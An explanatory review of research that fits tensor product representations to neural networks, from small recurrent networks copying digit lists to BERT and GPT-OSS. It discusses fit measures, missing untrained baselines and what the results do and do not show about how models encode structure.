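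For language models, the error measure also needs adjusting for scale. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few entries in these models' vectors can be so large that they dominate measures of similarity, even though they have little effect on the model's behaviour. Such entries can also dominate mean squared error, since an entry that varies a hundred times as much as another can contribute ten thousand times as much error. A decomposition network might then fit these "rogue dimensions" well and the rest poorly.

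McCoy and colleagues prevent this by z-scoring the vectors (subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation). They argue that this doesn't make the test any easier in principle, because z-scoring is reversible and the reverse step could be built into W and b. But it does change how heavily training weights different errors. With GPT-OSS, they reversed the z-scoring before returning the fitted vectors to the model, so the final test used vectors on the model's own scale.

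### Measures of fit

The mean squared error is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the scale of the target model's vectors. In Zhang and McCoy's experiments with sentences, the error for GPT-OSS was more than 50,000 times that for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference in scale between the two models' vectors.

For the sentence encoders, McCoy and colleagues divided the decomposition network's error by its error when trained on random vectors. A score of 0 is a perfect fit, and 1 means that the encoder's vectors are no easier to fit than noise. This partly accounts for the network's flexibility, because a network that could fit anything would fit noise too. But there is no obvious threshold for a good score. On Skip-thought's vectors, the network's error was less than half its error on random vectors, with scores of 0.42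 to 0.47 depending on the role scheme. Yet on a task with three possible answers, a classifier gave the same answer for Skip-thought's original and fitted vectors only 36% to 37% of the time, when chance was 33%.

Zhang and McCoy use R², the share of the variation in the vectors that the fit accounts for. If x is a target vector, x̂ its fitted version and x̄ the average of all the target vectors, then

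R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a decomposition network that always outputs the average vector, so reproducing features that every sentence shares does not raise the score. However, R² counts all variation equally, whether or not the target model uses it.

Substitution accuracy measures how well the fitted vectors work in the target model itself. Neither the decoder nor the decomposition network is trained further, so the decoder can't adapt to flaws in the fitted vectors. McCoy and colleagues also call this measure approximation accuracy in their 2026 study.

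The score has to be compared with the target model's own accuracy. For example, GPT-OSS solves 76% of the syllogisms, so 76% would be an excellent score. Because the measure counts correct outputs rather than outputs that match the target model's, a fitted vector can score higher than the original.

For encoders without a decoder that could reproduce the sentence, McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the original vectors for tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. They then froze the classifiers and measured how often the fitted vectors produced the same output as the originals. This is a weaker test because a classifier may use very little of the information in a vector. For an encoder trained on film reviews, agreement on whether two sentences were paraphrases was 98% to 99% under every role scheme, including bag-of-words. But the classifier's scores on the original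 vectors (66% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.80) are what it would get by always outputting "paraphrase" if about two-thirds of the pairs were paraphrases. The agreement may therefore be high only because the classifier gives the same output for almost any vectors.

### Where the measures disagree

Zhang and McCoy report both R² and substitution accuracy for networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. The last two have gates that control how much of the old hidden state to keep. All three kinds did their tasks perfectly on new lists. The decomposition networks used left-to-right roles, and their filler and role vectors each had 64 entries.

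| Target model | Task | R² | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | Copy | 0.985 | 100% |
| LSTM | Copy | 0.975 | 100% |
| GRU | Copy | 0.934 | 99.90% |
| Simple recurrent | Reverse | 0.833 | 100% |
| LSTM | Reverse | 0.972 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Reverse | 0.931 | 99.96% |
| Average | | 0.94 | 99.97% |

With 5,000 test lists for each network, the substitution accuracies amount to eight errors in 30,000 attempts. The reversing simple network had the lowest R², with about 17% of the variation in its vectors missing from the fit, but its decoder made no errors without that variation.

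The lists all have six numbers, so a network's vector depends only on which number is in each position. The decomposition network can represent any contribution that a number in a given position makes by itself, but it can't represent an effect of a combination, such as a 7 that contributes something different after a 2. The variation it misses must therefore come from such combinations or from imperfect fitting. R² measures how completely a TPR describes the vector, while substitution accuracy measures whether it describes the part that the decoder needs.

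For sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", Zhang and McCoy report R² but not substitution accuracy. R² ranged from 0.90 to 0.94 for three embedding models and from 0.64 to 0.74 for the full stop's vector in three language models.

| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 |
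| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because they weren't trained to represent the sentence in the full stop's vector. The models also have to predict what comes next, which could well depend on the particular combination of subject, verb and object. The lists show that a missing quarter or third of the variation might not matter to the model's behaviour, but we can't tell from R² whether it does.

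Imperfect fitting may also account for some of the shortfall. In another experiment, Zhang and McCoy removed all sentences that had certain nouns in certain positions and trained new decomposition networks with the same settings. On new sentences that also lacked those combinations, R² for the three embedding models was between 0.96 and 0.99. The sentences had hardly changed, so the original figures probably understate how well a TPR can describe these vectors.

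### Controls, and the missing baseline

A high score means little unless the method has been shown to give low scores too. The letter experiments by McCoy and colleagues include the necessary controls: bag-of-words roles, new test lists, role schemes of different sizes, and a sorting task on which bag-of-words roles should do well.

None of these controls shows that the structure comes from training. The natural baseline for testing that is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Zhang and McCoy didn't fit the approximation to such a network, and neither did McCoy and colleagues in 2018. The main experiments in the 2026 study also use only trained target models.

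The omission matters because some architectures produce TPRs almost automatically. Consider a recurrent network that updates its hidden state by multiplying the old state by a matrix A and adding B times the new letter's vector. After three letters, starting from zero, the hidden state is

h = A²Bx₁ + ABx₂ + Bx₃

Each letter's contribution depends only on which letter it is and how far it is from the end, so the encoding is a linearly transformed TPR with right-to-left roles, whatever random numbers A and B contain. Real recurrent networks also apply a nonlinear function at each step, but that function is often close to linear when the values are small. An untrained network might therefore have a high R².

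Some indirect evidence suggests that training matters. In the 2018 study, left-to-right roles fit recurrent networks that learned to copy lists much better than right-to-left roles did, while the opposite was true for networks with the same architecture that learned to reverse lists. An untrained network has no task, so its architecture can't explain this difference. The result for the copying networks is also the opposite of what the formula above predicts.

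An untrained baseline would be more useful for language models, because there is no comparable evidence from training the same architecture on different tasks. Substitution accuracy would not work directly, since an untrained model gives no correct answers to preserve. Researchers could instead compare R², or train a new decoder on the untrained model's vectors, as McCoy and colleagues did with trained models' vectors for full stops. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of an R² of 0.64 to 0.74 comes from what the models learned.

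## Reading the fit in small networks trained on sequence tasks

If a network succeeds at a task that requires order, such as copying or reversing a list, but its decoder fails on the fitted vectors, those vectors must lack something the decoder uses. McCoy and colleagues relied on this in their 2018 study, which began with three kinds of network that learned to copy lists of digits.

### Copying digits

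The experiments used 50,000 different generated lists of one to six digits, averaging 5.2 digits, with 40,000 for training, 5,000 for tuning and 5,000 for testing. All three networks used GRUs and passed a single 60-entry vector from encoder to decoder.

The one-way network read the list from left to right and wrote its output the same way. The two-way (bidirectional) network had one encoder reading from each end, each producing a vector with 30 entries. Its decoder also ran from both ends and combined the two halves to choose each digit. The tree network received a tree along with the digits. Its encoder merged neighbouring vectors along the branches until one was left, and its decoder split that vector branch by branch.

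McCoy and colleagues expected each network's roles to match its design, with left-to-right roles in the one-way network, bidirectional roles in the two-way network and tree-position roles in the tree network. The table gives each network's own copying accuracy and the substitution accuracy for each role scheme, averaged over five training runs.

| | One-way network | Two-way network | Tree network |
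|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at copying | 99.9% | 83.4% | 98.9% |
| Left-to-right roles | 87.1% | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| Right-to-left roles | 11.2% | 12.4% | 6.9% |
| Bidirectional roles | 99.2% | 17.9% | 7.6% |
| Wickelroles | 27.9% | 16.6% | 9.5% |
| Tree-position roles | 24.6% | 12.8% | 95.8% |
| Bag-of-words roles | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The tree network matched the prediction, and the one-way network nearly did. Left-to-right roles fitted the one-way network fairly well, at 87%, but bidirectional roles were better by 12 points. Right-to-left roles reached only 11%. The two one-way schemes give different results because each role vector is used for lists of different lengths; on lists of a single length, the schemes are equivalent. The network encodes a digit that is second from the left in nearly, but not exactly, the same way whether the list has three digits or six. McCoy and colleagues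 call these roles "mildly bidirectional".

The low scores are not as bad as they look, because one wrong digit makes the whole list count as wrong. If errors were independent, getting 11% of lists right would mean getting about two-thirds of the digits right.

### Three readings of a poor fit

No scheme came close to fitting the two-way network. The best reached 18%, while the network itself copied 83% of the lists. McCoy and colleagues offer three explanations:

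1. The network uses a TPR with roles that they didn't test.
2. It encodes structure in some way that isn't a TPR.
3. It never learned a robust way to encode structure, which could also explain why it copied less accurately than the others.

They suspected that 60 entries were too few to divide between two directions. The decoder had even fewer, because a linear layer reduced the 60 entries to 30 before either half of the decoder received them.

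The third explanation can mean at most that the network's method is unreliable or irregular. The vectors must contain information about order, because six different digits can appear in 720 orders, and a network whose vectors encoded only which digits were present could not copy 83% of the lists.

The first explanation also leaves fewer possibilities than it seems to, because bidirectional roles can imitate any scheme in which a digit's role depends only on its position and the length of the list. If the fitting worked properly, an untested scheme could explain the result only if its roles depended on the digits themselves, perhaps by combining a digit's position with its neighbours. Wickelroles and tree-position roles, which both depend on the digits, also failed.

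Zhang and McCoy report R², the share of variation in the vectors that the fit explains, for their networks, but the 2018 study does not include it for the two-way network. A high R² would suggest that the two-way network uses something close to a TPR and that the decoder is sensitive to small errors. A low R² would suggest a different kind of code.

### Swapping encoders and decoders

McCoy and colleagues also combined each kind of encoder with each kind of decoder, which helps locate the problem. The table shows the best-fitting scheme for each combination on the copying task, with the network's own accuracy in brackets.

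| | One-way encoder | Two-way encoder | Tree encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way decoder | Bidirectional, 99.2% (99.9%) | Bidirectional, 92.1% (99.3%) | Bidirectional, 86.5% (98.1%) |
| Two-way decoder | Bidirectional and Wickelroles, 40.0% (94.9%) | Bidirectional, 17.9% (83.4%) | Wickelroles, 56.9% (89.1%) |
| Tree decoder | Tree-position, 88.1% (97.9%) | Tree-position, 83.5% (96.7%) | Tree-position, 95.8% (98.9%) |

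The decoder largely determines the roles. Bidirectional roles fit a two-way encoder's code well when the encoder is trained with a one-way decoder, and tree-position roles fit it well when the encoder is trained with a tree decoder. This is probably because the encoder's only training signal comes back through the decoder, so training favours codes that the decoder can easily decode. The encoder also has some influence. Among networks with one-way decoders, tree-position roles reached 53% with a tree encoder, but only 25% with a one-way encoder and 21% with a two-way encoder.

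The poor fits all occur with two-way decoders, and poor performance on the task doesn't fully explain them. With a one-way encoder and a two-way decoder, the network copied 95% of lists correctly, but no scheme got above 40%. The network clearly had a workable way to encode order, so the third explanation is less convincing, at least for this network.

Two-way decoders don't always prevent a good fit either. McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to interleave digits, alternating between the left and right ends of the list. On this task, bidirectional roles reached 60% for the fully two-way network and 73% for a one-way encoder with a two-way decoder. These scores are well below the networks' own accuracies of 94% and 97%, but far better than the scores for copying.

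### Changing the size of the network and testing rival codes

Training larger networks or testing a specific alternative to the code that failed could also separate the explanations. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) did both with one-way GRUs in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Their networks had hidden states of 48 to 1,024 entries and repeated lists of up to nine symbols, chosen from 30.

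They first hypothesized that each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions in the vector that holds only the symbol in that position. To test this, they replaced the contents of some of these subspaces with those from another list and checked whether the output changed to match. This always worked in the largest networks, and it worked 91% of the time when the vector had 512 entries. It never worked with 48 or 64 entries, although those networks repeated 95% and 97% of lists correctly.

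Csordás and colleagues noticed that, in the small networks, the gates controlling how much new information enters the hidden state closed gradually as the list went on. This suggested a systematic code in which each symbol has the same direction in every position, and its position determines the size of its contribution. The decoder reads the largest contribution first. When it receives that symbol back as input, it removes the contribution and can then read the next largest. Edits based on this rule worked 83% of the time in networks with 48 entries in the hidden state and 87% of the time in those with 64.

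Here too, the encoding depended on the decoder. When Csordás and colleagues stopped feeding the decoder its own outputs, the networks didn't learn the onion code. With 128 entries, they gave each position its own subspace, and with 64, they encoded pairs of neighbouring symbols. With 48, they did poorly on the task, and edits based on any of the three hypotheses worked at most 24% of the time.

That last case closely resembles the two-way network. McCoy and colleagues' 2018 decoders also didn't receive their own outputs, and the two-way decoder had only 30 entries to work from. This makes lack of space a plausible cause of the poor fit, although the tasks and architectures differ. Training a larger two-way network would test this directly. If it copied perfectly and bidirectional roles fitted it, the original network was probably too small to learn a clean code. If it copied perfectly but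 none of the tested role schemes fitted it, an untested scheme or a code that isn't a TPR would be more likely.

Csordás and colleagues present the onion code as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode everything as directions. It isn't clearly a counterexample to the TPR hypothesis, because a linearly transformed TPR can reproduce a binding scheme that multiplies each symbol's vector by a scale for its position and adds up the results.

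In the simplest onion code, each position's role is a single number, so the role vectors are linearly dependent and no linear operation can unbind the symbols. The network still recovers them because its decoder is nonlinear and removes one symbol at a time. A test that looks for separate subspaces can therefore fail on a network whose vectors have the form of a TPR.

### How the task changes the roles

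McCoy and colleagues then kept the one-way encoder and decoder and changed the task. For the list 4 3 6 5 1 3, the four tasks require these outputs:

- Copying: 4 3 6 5 1 3
- Reversing: 3 1 5 6 3 4
- Interleaving: 4 3 3 1 6 5
- Sorting: 1 3 3 4 5 6

The networks did each task almost perfectly. The substitution accuracies, again averaged over five runs, were very different.

| Role scheme | Copying | Reversing | Interleaving | Sorting |
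|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 87% | 6% | 27% | 90% |
| Right-to-left | 11% | 99% | 18% | 90% |
| Bidirectional | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Wickelroles | 28% | 18% | 63% | 88% |
| Tree-position | 25% | 20% | 36% | 89% |
| Bag-of-words | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |

In the first three columns, the roles follow the order of the output. Left-to-right roles fit well for copying, which outputs the leftmost digit first, and right-to-left roles fit almost perfectly for reversing, which starts with the rightmost. In interleaving, a digit's place in the output depends on its distance from both ends, and neither left-to-right nor right-to-left roles fit.

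This suggests using a digit's position in the output as its role, which is simpler than bidirectional roles and would need only six roles for lists of up to six digits. The scheme would be equivalent to left-to-right roles for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing, but a new test for interleaving. If it fitted as well as bidirectional roles, the interleaving network would not need a separate role for every pair of counts.

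Sorting is different because the input order doesn't matter. The lists 3 1 1 6 and 6 1 3 1 both become 1 1 3 6, so the encoder only has to record how many times each digit occurs. A sum of digit vectors with the same role can do this, which is why bag-of-words roles reach 89% on sorting but score almost zero on the other tasks. The remaining schemes can reproduce a bag of words, so their similar scores don't show that the sorting network uses positions.

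The network itself sorted perfectly, so its own errors don't explain the 11% shortfall. One possible cause is repeated digits. A bag-of-words code has to add the same vector for the second 1 as for the first, whereas a GRU may respond less to the second. The encoder matters, because bag-of-words roles scored 99.8% or more for sorting networks with a tree encoder and a one-way or two-way decoder.

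The sorting results also show roughly how far a fit can fall short of the best possible one. In the fully two-way sorting network, bag-of-words roles scored 93% and Wickelroles 84%, even though Wickelroles could have matched them. Wickelroles have many more vectors to learn from the same lists, which probably made the fit worse on new lists. Small differences between schemes therefore don't mean much, especially when the schemes differ greatly in size, but the gap between 6% and 99% for reversing is large enough to be meaningful.

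McCoy and colleagues concluded that recurrent networks learn compositional representations only when the task requires them. Their results for one-way decoders support this, but those for tree decoders don't. Sorting networks with tree decoders fitted tree-position roles at 82% to 98% and bag-of-words roles at only 25% to 28%. It seems that a decoder can impose structure on the code even when the task doesn't need it. (The trees group digits by value, however, so a digit's place in the tree also carries some information about its rank.)

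### Letters, and networks without recurrence

All the 2018 copying networks were recurrent, so their TPRs could have been a by-product of recurrence. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis with GRUs, transformers, bottleneck transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP is a simple network that processes the whole list at once, padded with blanks, and produces all the output letters together.

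Each architecture learned to copy, reverse and interleave lists of one to six letters. McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and task and fitted five role schemes to each network, making 600 decomposition networks. All the target networks did their tasks nearly perfectly.

Bidirectional roles fitted well throughout. Their lowest average was 97.3%, for the bottleneck transformers that reversed lists, and the other 11 averages were above 99%. The worst of the ten reversing GRUs scored 99.98%. Bag-of-words roles did badly in every condition. With some exceptions, the one-way schemes followed the same pattern as in 2018: left-to-right was better for copying, right-to-left for reversing, and neither worked well for interleaving.

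These results show that TPRs are not specific to recurrent networks, but some are weaker evidence than others that networks learn TPRs. The MLP has much of the structure built in. Its first step multiplies the letter vector in each position by weights for that position and adds the results, which gives a linearly transformed TPR with left-to-right roles whatever the weights are. McCoy and colleagues fitted the vector immediately after the next operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. That operation could still make the fit poor, but a good fit is much less surprising in the MLP than in a GRU.

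McCoy and colleagues modelled each of the standard transformer's vectors as a single role-filler pair, so the close fit shows only that a vector depends mostly on its own letter and that letter's position.

The bottleneck transformer has the same four layers and 64 entries per vector, but it has to encode up to six letters, in order, in one vector. Its score of 97.3% is therefore more informative than a higher score for the standard transformer.

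The GRU result shows that a TPR can fit closely in conditions similar to those in which the search for separate subspaces failed. The copying GRU had a hidden state with 64 entries and received its own previous outputs, like the small networks that Csordás and colleagues studied, and it used a similar number of symbols. Bidirectional roles fitted it at over 99%. This doesn't prove that a TPR would fit an onion code, because the GRU's lists were shorter and nobody has checked whether it learned such a code.

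The 2026 study didn't include two-way or tree decoders, so its uniformly high scores don't explain the 2018 failures. The scores also don't rule out atomic pair encoding, which McCoy and colleagues tested separately by withholding role-filler pairs.

### Less complete fits for sorting letters

McCoy and colleagues also trained the four architectures to sort letters alphabetically. The MLP needed 128 entries for this instead of 64. Bag-of-words roles fitted all four at least reasonably well, as expected, but were not the best scheme for any of them.

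| Architecture | Accuracy at sorting | Best-fitting roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 97.3% | Alphabetical | 97.9% |
| GRU | Over 99% | Wickelroles | 93.5% |
| Transformer | Over 99% | Alphabetical | 87.1% |
| Bottleneck transformer | Over 99% | Wickelroles | 97.9% |

The fitted vectors worked slightly better than the MLP's own vectors, but they fell short of those of the GRU and the standard transformer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these two networks may only roughly approximate a TPR, or that they may use a scheme that combines several kinds of role. Linear position, alphabetical rank and neighbouring letters each improved some fits, so a scheme with all three might do better still.

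Wickelroles' success in sorting is weak evidence that the network uses them, because the correct output doesn't depend on which letters are adjacent in the input. They may do well because they let a letter's contribution vary with its neighbours, which could help capture irregularities in the code even if the network doesn't use these roles.

For the standard transformer, the problem may be the number of role-filler pairs rather than the roles. To place a letter in alphabetical order, the network has to compare it with the others, so the letter's vector may hold information about them. A single pair can include the letter's rank but not the identities of the other letters. Fitting each vector as a sum of pairs for the whole list would test this. McCoy and colleagues made a similar comparison in GPT-OSS with their "self" and "all" hypotheses.

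In most of the architectures, bidirectional roles also fitted better than bag-of-words roles, so the vectors still contained some information about the original order. Sorting does not need that information, but training did not require the networks to remove it.

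## Applying the test to sentence encoders and large language models

A network that copies or reverses lists has to encode order, so only its method of encoding is in question. Networks trained on ordinary language may encode much less structure. Deciding whether a film review is favourable, for example, depends more on which words it contains than on their order. The earliest fits to such networks showed only weak signs of structure. In 2026, fits to large language models showed much clearer signs on sentences and tasks that require structure.

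### Four early sentence encoders

In their 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues fitted decomposition networks to four encoders that turn a sentence into a single vector.

| Encoder | Design | Training task | Vector size |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | Two-way recurrent network | Entailment | 4,096 |
| Skip-thought | One-way recurrent network | Predicting the sentence before or after | 2,400 |
| SST | Merges words along a parse tree | Sentiment of film reviews | 25 |
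| SPINN | Merges words along a parse tree | Entailment | 300 |

In the entailment task, a network has to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

The role schemes were the same as in the digit experiments, except that Wickelroles were left out. For most encoders, the choice of scheme made little difference to the error. On InferSent's vectors, for example, bag-of-words roles had an error of 0.19 and the other schemes had errors of 0.16 to 0.18, where 1 is the error on random vectors. The scheme made a clear difference only for SST, where tree-position roles had an error of 0.17 and every other scheme had an error of at least 0.24.

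The results were similar when measured by how closely the classifiers' outputs for the fitted vectors matched those for the original vectors. Averaged over sentiment, paraphrase and sentence similarity tasks, bag-of-words roles came within two points of the best structured scheme for InferSent, SST and SPINN, and were the best scheme for Skip-thought. The same roles had scored almost zero on digit copying.

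Entailment was the exception. The table shows how often the classifier's answers agreed, when chance was 33%.

| Encoder | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Tree-position | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 77% | 74% | 77% | 77% | 71% |
| Skip-thought | 37% | 37% | 36% | 36% | 37% |
| SST | 48% | 51% | 49% | 67% | 49% |
| SPINN | 72% | 72% | 73% | 76% | 58% |

Tree-position roles did best for SST and SPINN, which is unsurprising because both encoders merge words in the order of a tree. For SST, tree roles beat bag-of-words roles by 18 points and reproduced more of what was in the original vectors, but the extra detail didn't help the classifier find the right answer. The classifier got only 42% of the entailment questions right with the original vectors, and 40% to 41% with the fitted ones, whichever roles they used.

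SPINN is a better test because its classifier was right 79% of the time with the original vectors. With fitted vectors, accuracy fell to 69% for tree roles and 54% for bag-of-words roles, so the classifier depended on structure. But when McCoy and colleagues trained new classifiers on the fitted vectors, accuracy rose to 73% for tree roles and 71% for bag-of-words roles. A classifier could therefore do the task almost as well without the structure that SPINN's original classifier used.

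This fits McCoy and colleagues' proposed explanation that the encoders' training tasks did little to favor encoding structure. In 2016, Parikh and colleagues had shown that a model could do well on the same entailment data without using word order. Networks that learned to sort digits had also kept little information about order.

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the encoders' vectors are a bag of words plus some structural information that is incomplete and not always present. Their tests with sentence analogies also suggested weak structure. They acknowledged that the encoders may instead use roles nobody had tried, or a systematic code that isn't a TPR. The conjecture has little support for Skip-thought, since even the bag-of-words part fit its vectors badly.

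Zhang and McCoy got much closer fits from three recent embedding models, with R² over 0.90 for each, but their sentences were easier to fit because they share one form and a small vocabulary, whereas the 2018 fits covered natural sentences of many kinds. A bag of words might also explain much of the variation if replacing "chef" with "actor" changes the vector in a similar way whether the word is the subject or the object. Fitting bag-of-words roles to the same vectors would show how much the structured roles add.

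### BERT

BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. It places a special token before each input, and this token's vector can contain information from the whole sentence. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) fitted decomposition networks to this vector at each of BERT's 12 layers.

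The BERT study largely followed the 2018 method. The sentences came from the same entailment corpus, and the filler vectors were linear transformations of BERT's input word vectors. The study compared the same five role schemes, taking the tree positions from an automatic parser, and added a control that assigned roles from random trees. If tree roles did well only because there were many of them, random trees should have done about as well.

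The table gives the mean squared error in thousandths for four of the layers, averaged over five runs.

| Role scheme | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.5 | 3.4 | 17.9 | 30.5 |
| Right-to-left | 0.4 | 3.2 | 20.3 | 33.9 |
| Bidirectional | 2.5 | 5.3 | 20.1 | 33.4 |
| Tree-position | 0.5 | 3.7 | 15.5 | 27.8 |
| Random tree | 0.5 | 3.8 | 21.4 | 34.0 |
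| Bag-of-words | 0.6 | 3.9 | 22.1 | 34.8 |

Tree-position roles had the lowest error at every layer from 5 to 12. Random trees did only slightly better than a bag of words, so the number of roles doesn't explain the result. Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT implicitly implements a tree-based scheme.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Jawahar and colleagues report no baseline, such as the error on random vectors, so we can't tell whether any of the fits is good. In the upper layers, tree roles reduced the bag-of-words error by between a sixth and a third, so most of the error remained. They also didn't put the fitted vectors back into BERT or give them to a classifier, so the part of the vector that tree roles explain may not affect what BERT does.

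The bidirectional results are another reason for caution. Bidirectional roles can reproduce left-to-right roles exactly, yet their error was higher at every layer, probably because many pairs of left and right positions are rare in sentences of varying length. At layer 12, their error was 2.9 thousandths higher than that of left-to-right roles, while the error of tree roles was only 2.7 thousandths lower. Imperfect fitting can therefore produce differences as large as the one between trees and word order. Tree roles have a larger and more convincing advantage over random trees. This suggests that the vector reflects something related to the parse, which is a weaker claim than that BERT encodes sentences as trees.

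### Full stops in seven language models

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues applied the method to seven open-weight language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They needed open weights to access the models' internal vectors, and they chose the largest recent model from each family that would run on a single GPU. In each model, they analysed the vector for the full stop at five depths.

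To test the fitted vectors, the researchers gave them to the separately trained decoders. These six-layer transformers had learned to reconstruct the preceding text from the models' real vectors.

| Input | Role schemes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of three to five nouns | Bidirectional, predecessor, bag-of-words | Bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors; predecessor roles did much worse |
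| Simple sentences ("The spy helped the poet") | Subject, verb and object | Perfect accuracy |
| Complex sentences | Bidirectional, syntactic, bag-of-words | Bidirectional roles did well, and much better than syntactic roles |

The simple sentences show that a TPR can preserve who helped whom, but they are an easy test. McCoy and colleagues generated all 102,400 possible sentences and trained on 80% of them, so each noun appeared as the subject about 1,000 times in training. With that many examples, the decomposition network could have learned a separate code for each noun in each role, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the language models do the same.

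The complex sentences, generated by a small grammar, are more informative because they separate word order from syntax. In "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", the bidirectional role of "sailor" is ninth from the left and fourth from the right. Its syntactic role is subject of the verb in the "after" clause. Removing "polite" changes the bidirectional role but not the syntactic one.

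Bidirectional roles did better, which suggests that the full stop's vector mainly encodes the sentence as a sequence of words. (The decoders even reproduced these sentences more accurately from bidirectional fits than from the real vectors.) McCoy and colleagues found this surprising, because earlier work had found a good deal of syntax in language models. One possible explanation was that their decoder had to output the words in order, which might have favoured roles based on order.

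To test this, they trained new decoders to output a parse, either as the sentence with labelled brackets around each phrase or as a list of each word with the words that depend on it. The decomposition networks stayed the same. Bidirectional roles still did best with both kinds of decoder, so the original decoder's task doesn't explain the result. A decoder can produce a parse from a vector that contains only the word order, if it learns to parse the sentence itself.

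The vectors could still encode some syntax, even if they encode mostly word order. Testing a scheme that combined the two kinds of role would show whether syntax adds anything. McCoy and colleagues point out that other tokens might encode more syntax than the full stop does.

This study and the BERT study measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Jawahar and colleagues compared errors on natural sentences, while McCoy and colleagues compared how well a decoder could use the fitted vectors. The sentences McCoy and colleagues generated also have a limited range of lengths, so there were probably many more examples of each bidirectional role than in the BERT study.

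### Replacing the whole input in GPT-OSS

Because a newly trained decoder may rely on information that the language model ignores, McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20b produce its own answers from fitted vectors. They used six tasks:

| Task | Example input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
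| Python programs | A function that puts Q at the front of a list, applied to the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The spies who helped the poet avoided the tutor. | The spies who help the poet avoid the tutor. |
| Question formation | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

The actual problems were harder than some of these examples. Each syllogism came with four possible conclusions, and GPT-OSS had to return the first one that followed. Each program defined two functions and two lists before applying one of the functions to one of the lists, so the model had to keep track of which name referred to what. The sentences could contain adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses. To put a sentence into the present tense, the model had to find each verb's subject and check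 whether it was singular or plural.

McCoy and colleagues replaced the vector for every token from the start of the problem to the end of the prompt, at all 25 layers. "The spy helped the poet." has six tokens, counting the full stop, and five formatting tokens follow it, so for this sentence they replaced 11 × 25 = 275 vectors, each with 2,880 entries. GPT-OSS then generated its answer as usual.

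The comparison covered five role schemes. Four combine either bidirectional or task-specific roles with either the "self" hypothesis (a vector encodes only its own token) or the "all" hypothesis (it also encodes every earlier token). The fifth is a bag of words, in which each vector encodes its own token and every earlier one, and all tokens have the same role.

Bag-of-words roles are a weaker control here than for single vectors. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "spy" would encode "The" and "spy", and the vector for "helped" would encode the same two words plus "helped". A network could in principle recover the word order by comparing neighbouring vectors, even though no single vector would contain it.

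### The roles for "The spy helped the poet"

Task-specific (all), the most elaborate of the five schemes, gives each word a role that combines the word's own position with the position of the token whose vector is being fitted. In the table, each row is one fitted vector, and each column shows one word's role in that vector.

| Vector for | "The" | "spy" | "helped" | "the" | "poet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
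| The | subject article – subject article | | | | |
| spy | subject article – subject noun | subject noun – subject noun | | | |
| helped | subject article – verb | subject noun – verb | verb – verb | | |
| the | subject article – object article | subject noun – object article | verb – object article | object article – object article | |
| poet | subject article – object noun | subject noun – object noun | verb – object noun | object article – object noun | object noun – object noun |

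The upper right of the table is empty because GPT-OSS reads from left to right, so the vector for "spy" can't contain anything about "poet". The third row says that the vector for "helped" is a sum of three bindings:

vector for "helped" ≈ W · flatten(The ⊗ r₁ + spy ⊗ r₂ + helped ⊗ r₃) + b

Here r₁ is the vector for the role "subject article – verb", r₂ for "subject noun – verb" and r₃ for "verb – verb". In the vector for "poet", "spy" has the same filler vector, but its role is now "subject noun – object noun". The subject's contribution to the verb's vector can therefore be quite different from its contribution to the object's.

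The design of GPT-OSS also makes paired roles a natural choice. Like other transformers, it passes information between tokens through attention. It computes one vector, the query, from the current token and another, the key, from the earlier token. How closely the two match determines how much information the current token receives from the earlier one. So the influence of "spy" on "helped" depends on both tokens, as the paired role does.

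### How well the fitted vectors worked

Task-specific (all) roles did best on all six tasks, and GPT-OSS was almost as accurate with the vectors fitted using these roles as with its own. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic, or about 47 of the 2,000 test problems. The schemes in which each vector encodes only its own token did worse, which is evidence that GPT-OSS combines several pieces of information in one vector. Bidirectional (all) roles came close to the task-specific (all) roles on the three sentence tasks.

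Arithmetic may have lost the most because it involves interactions that a TPR can't represent. For 7 + −6 × 3, the fitted vectors are sums of separate contributions from each token. If GPT-OSS normally starts computing −6 × 3 while it processes the problem, some of its vectors will depend on the combination of the two numbers, and the fit will lose that part. The small loss suggests that the model can still do most of the calculation afterwards, from the numbers and their roles.

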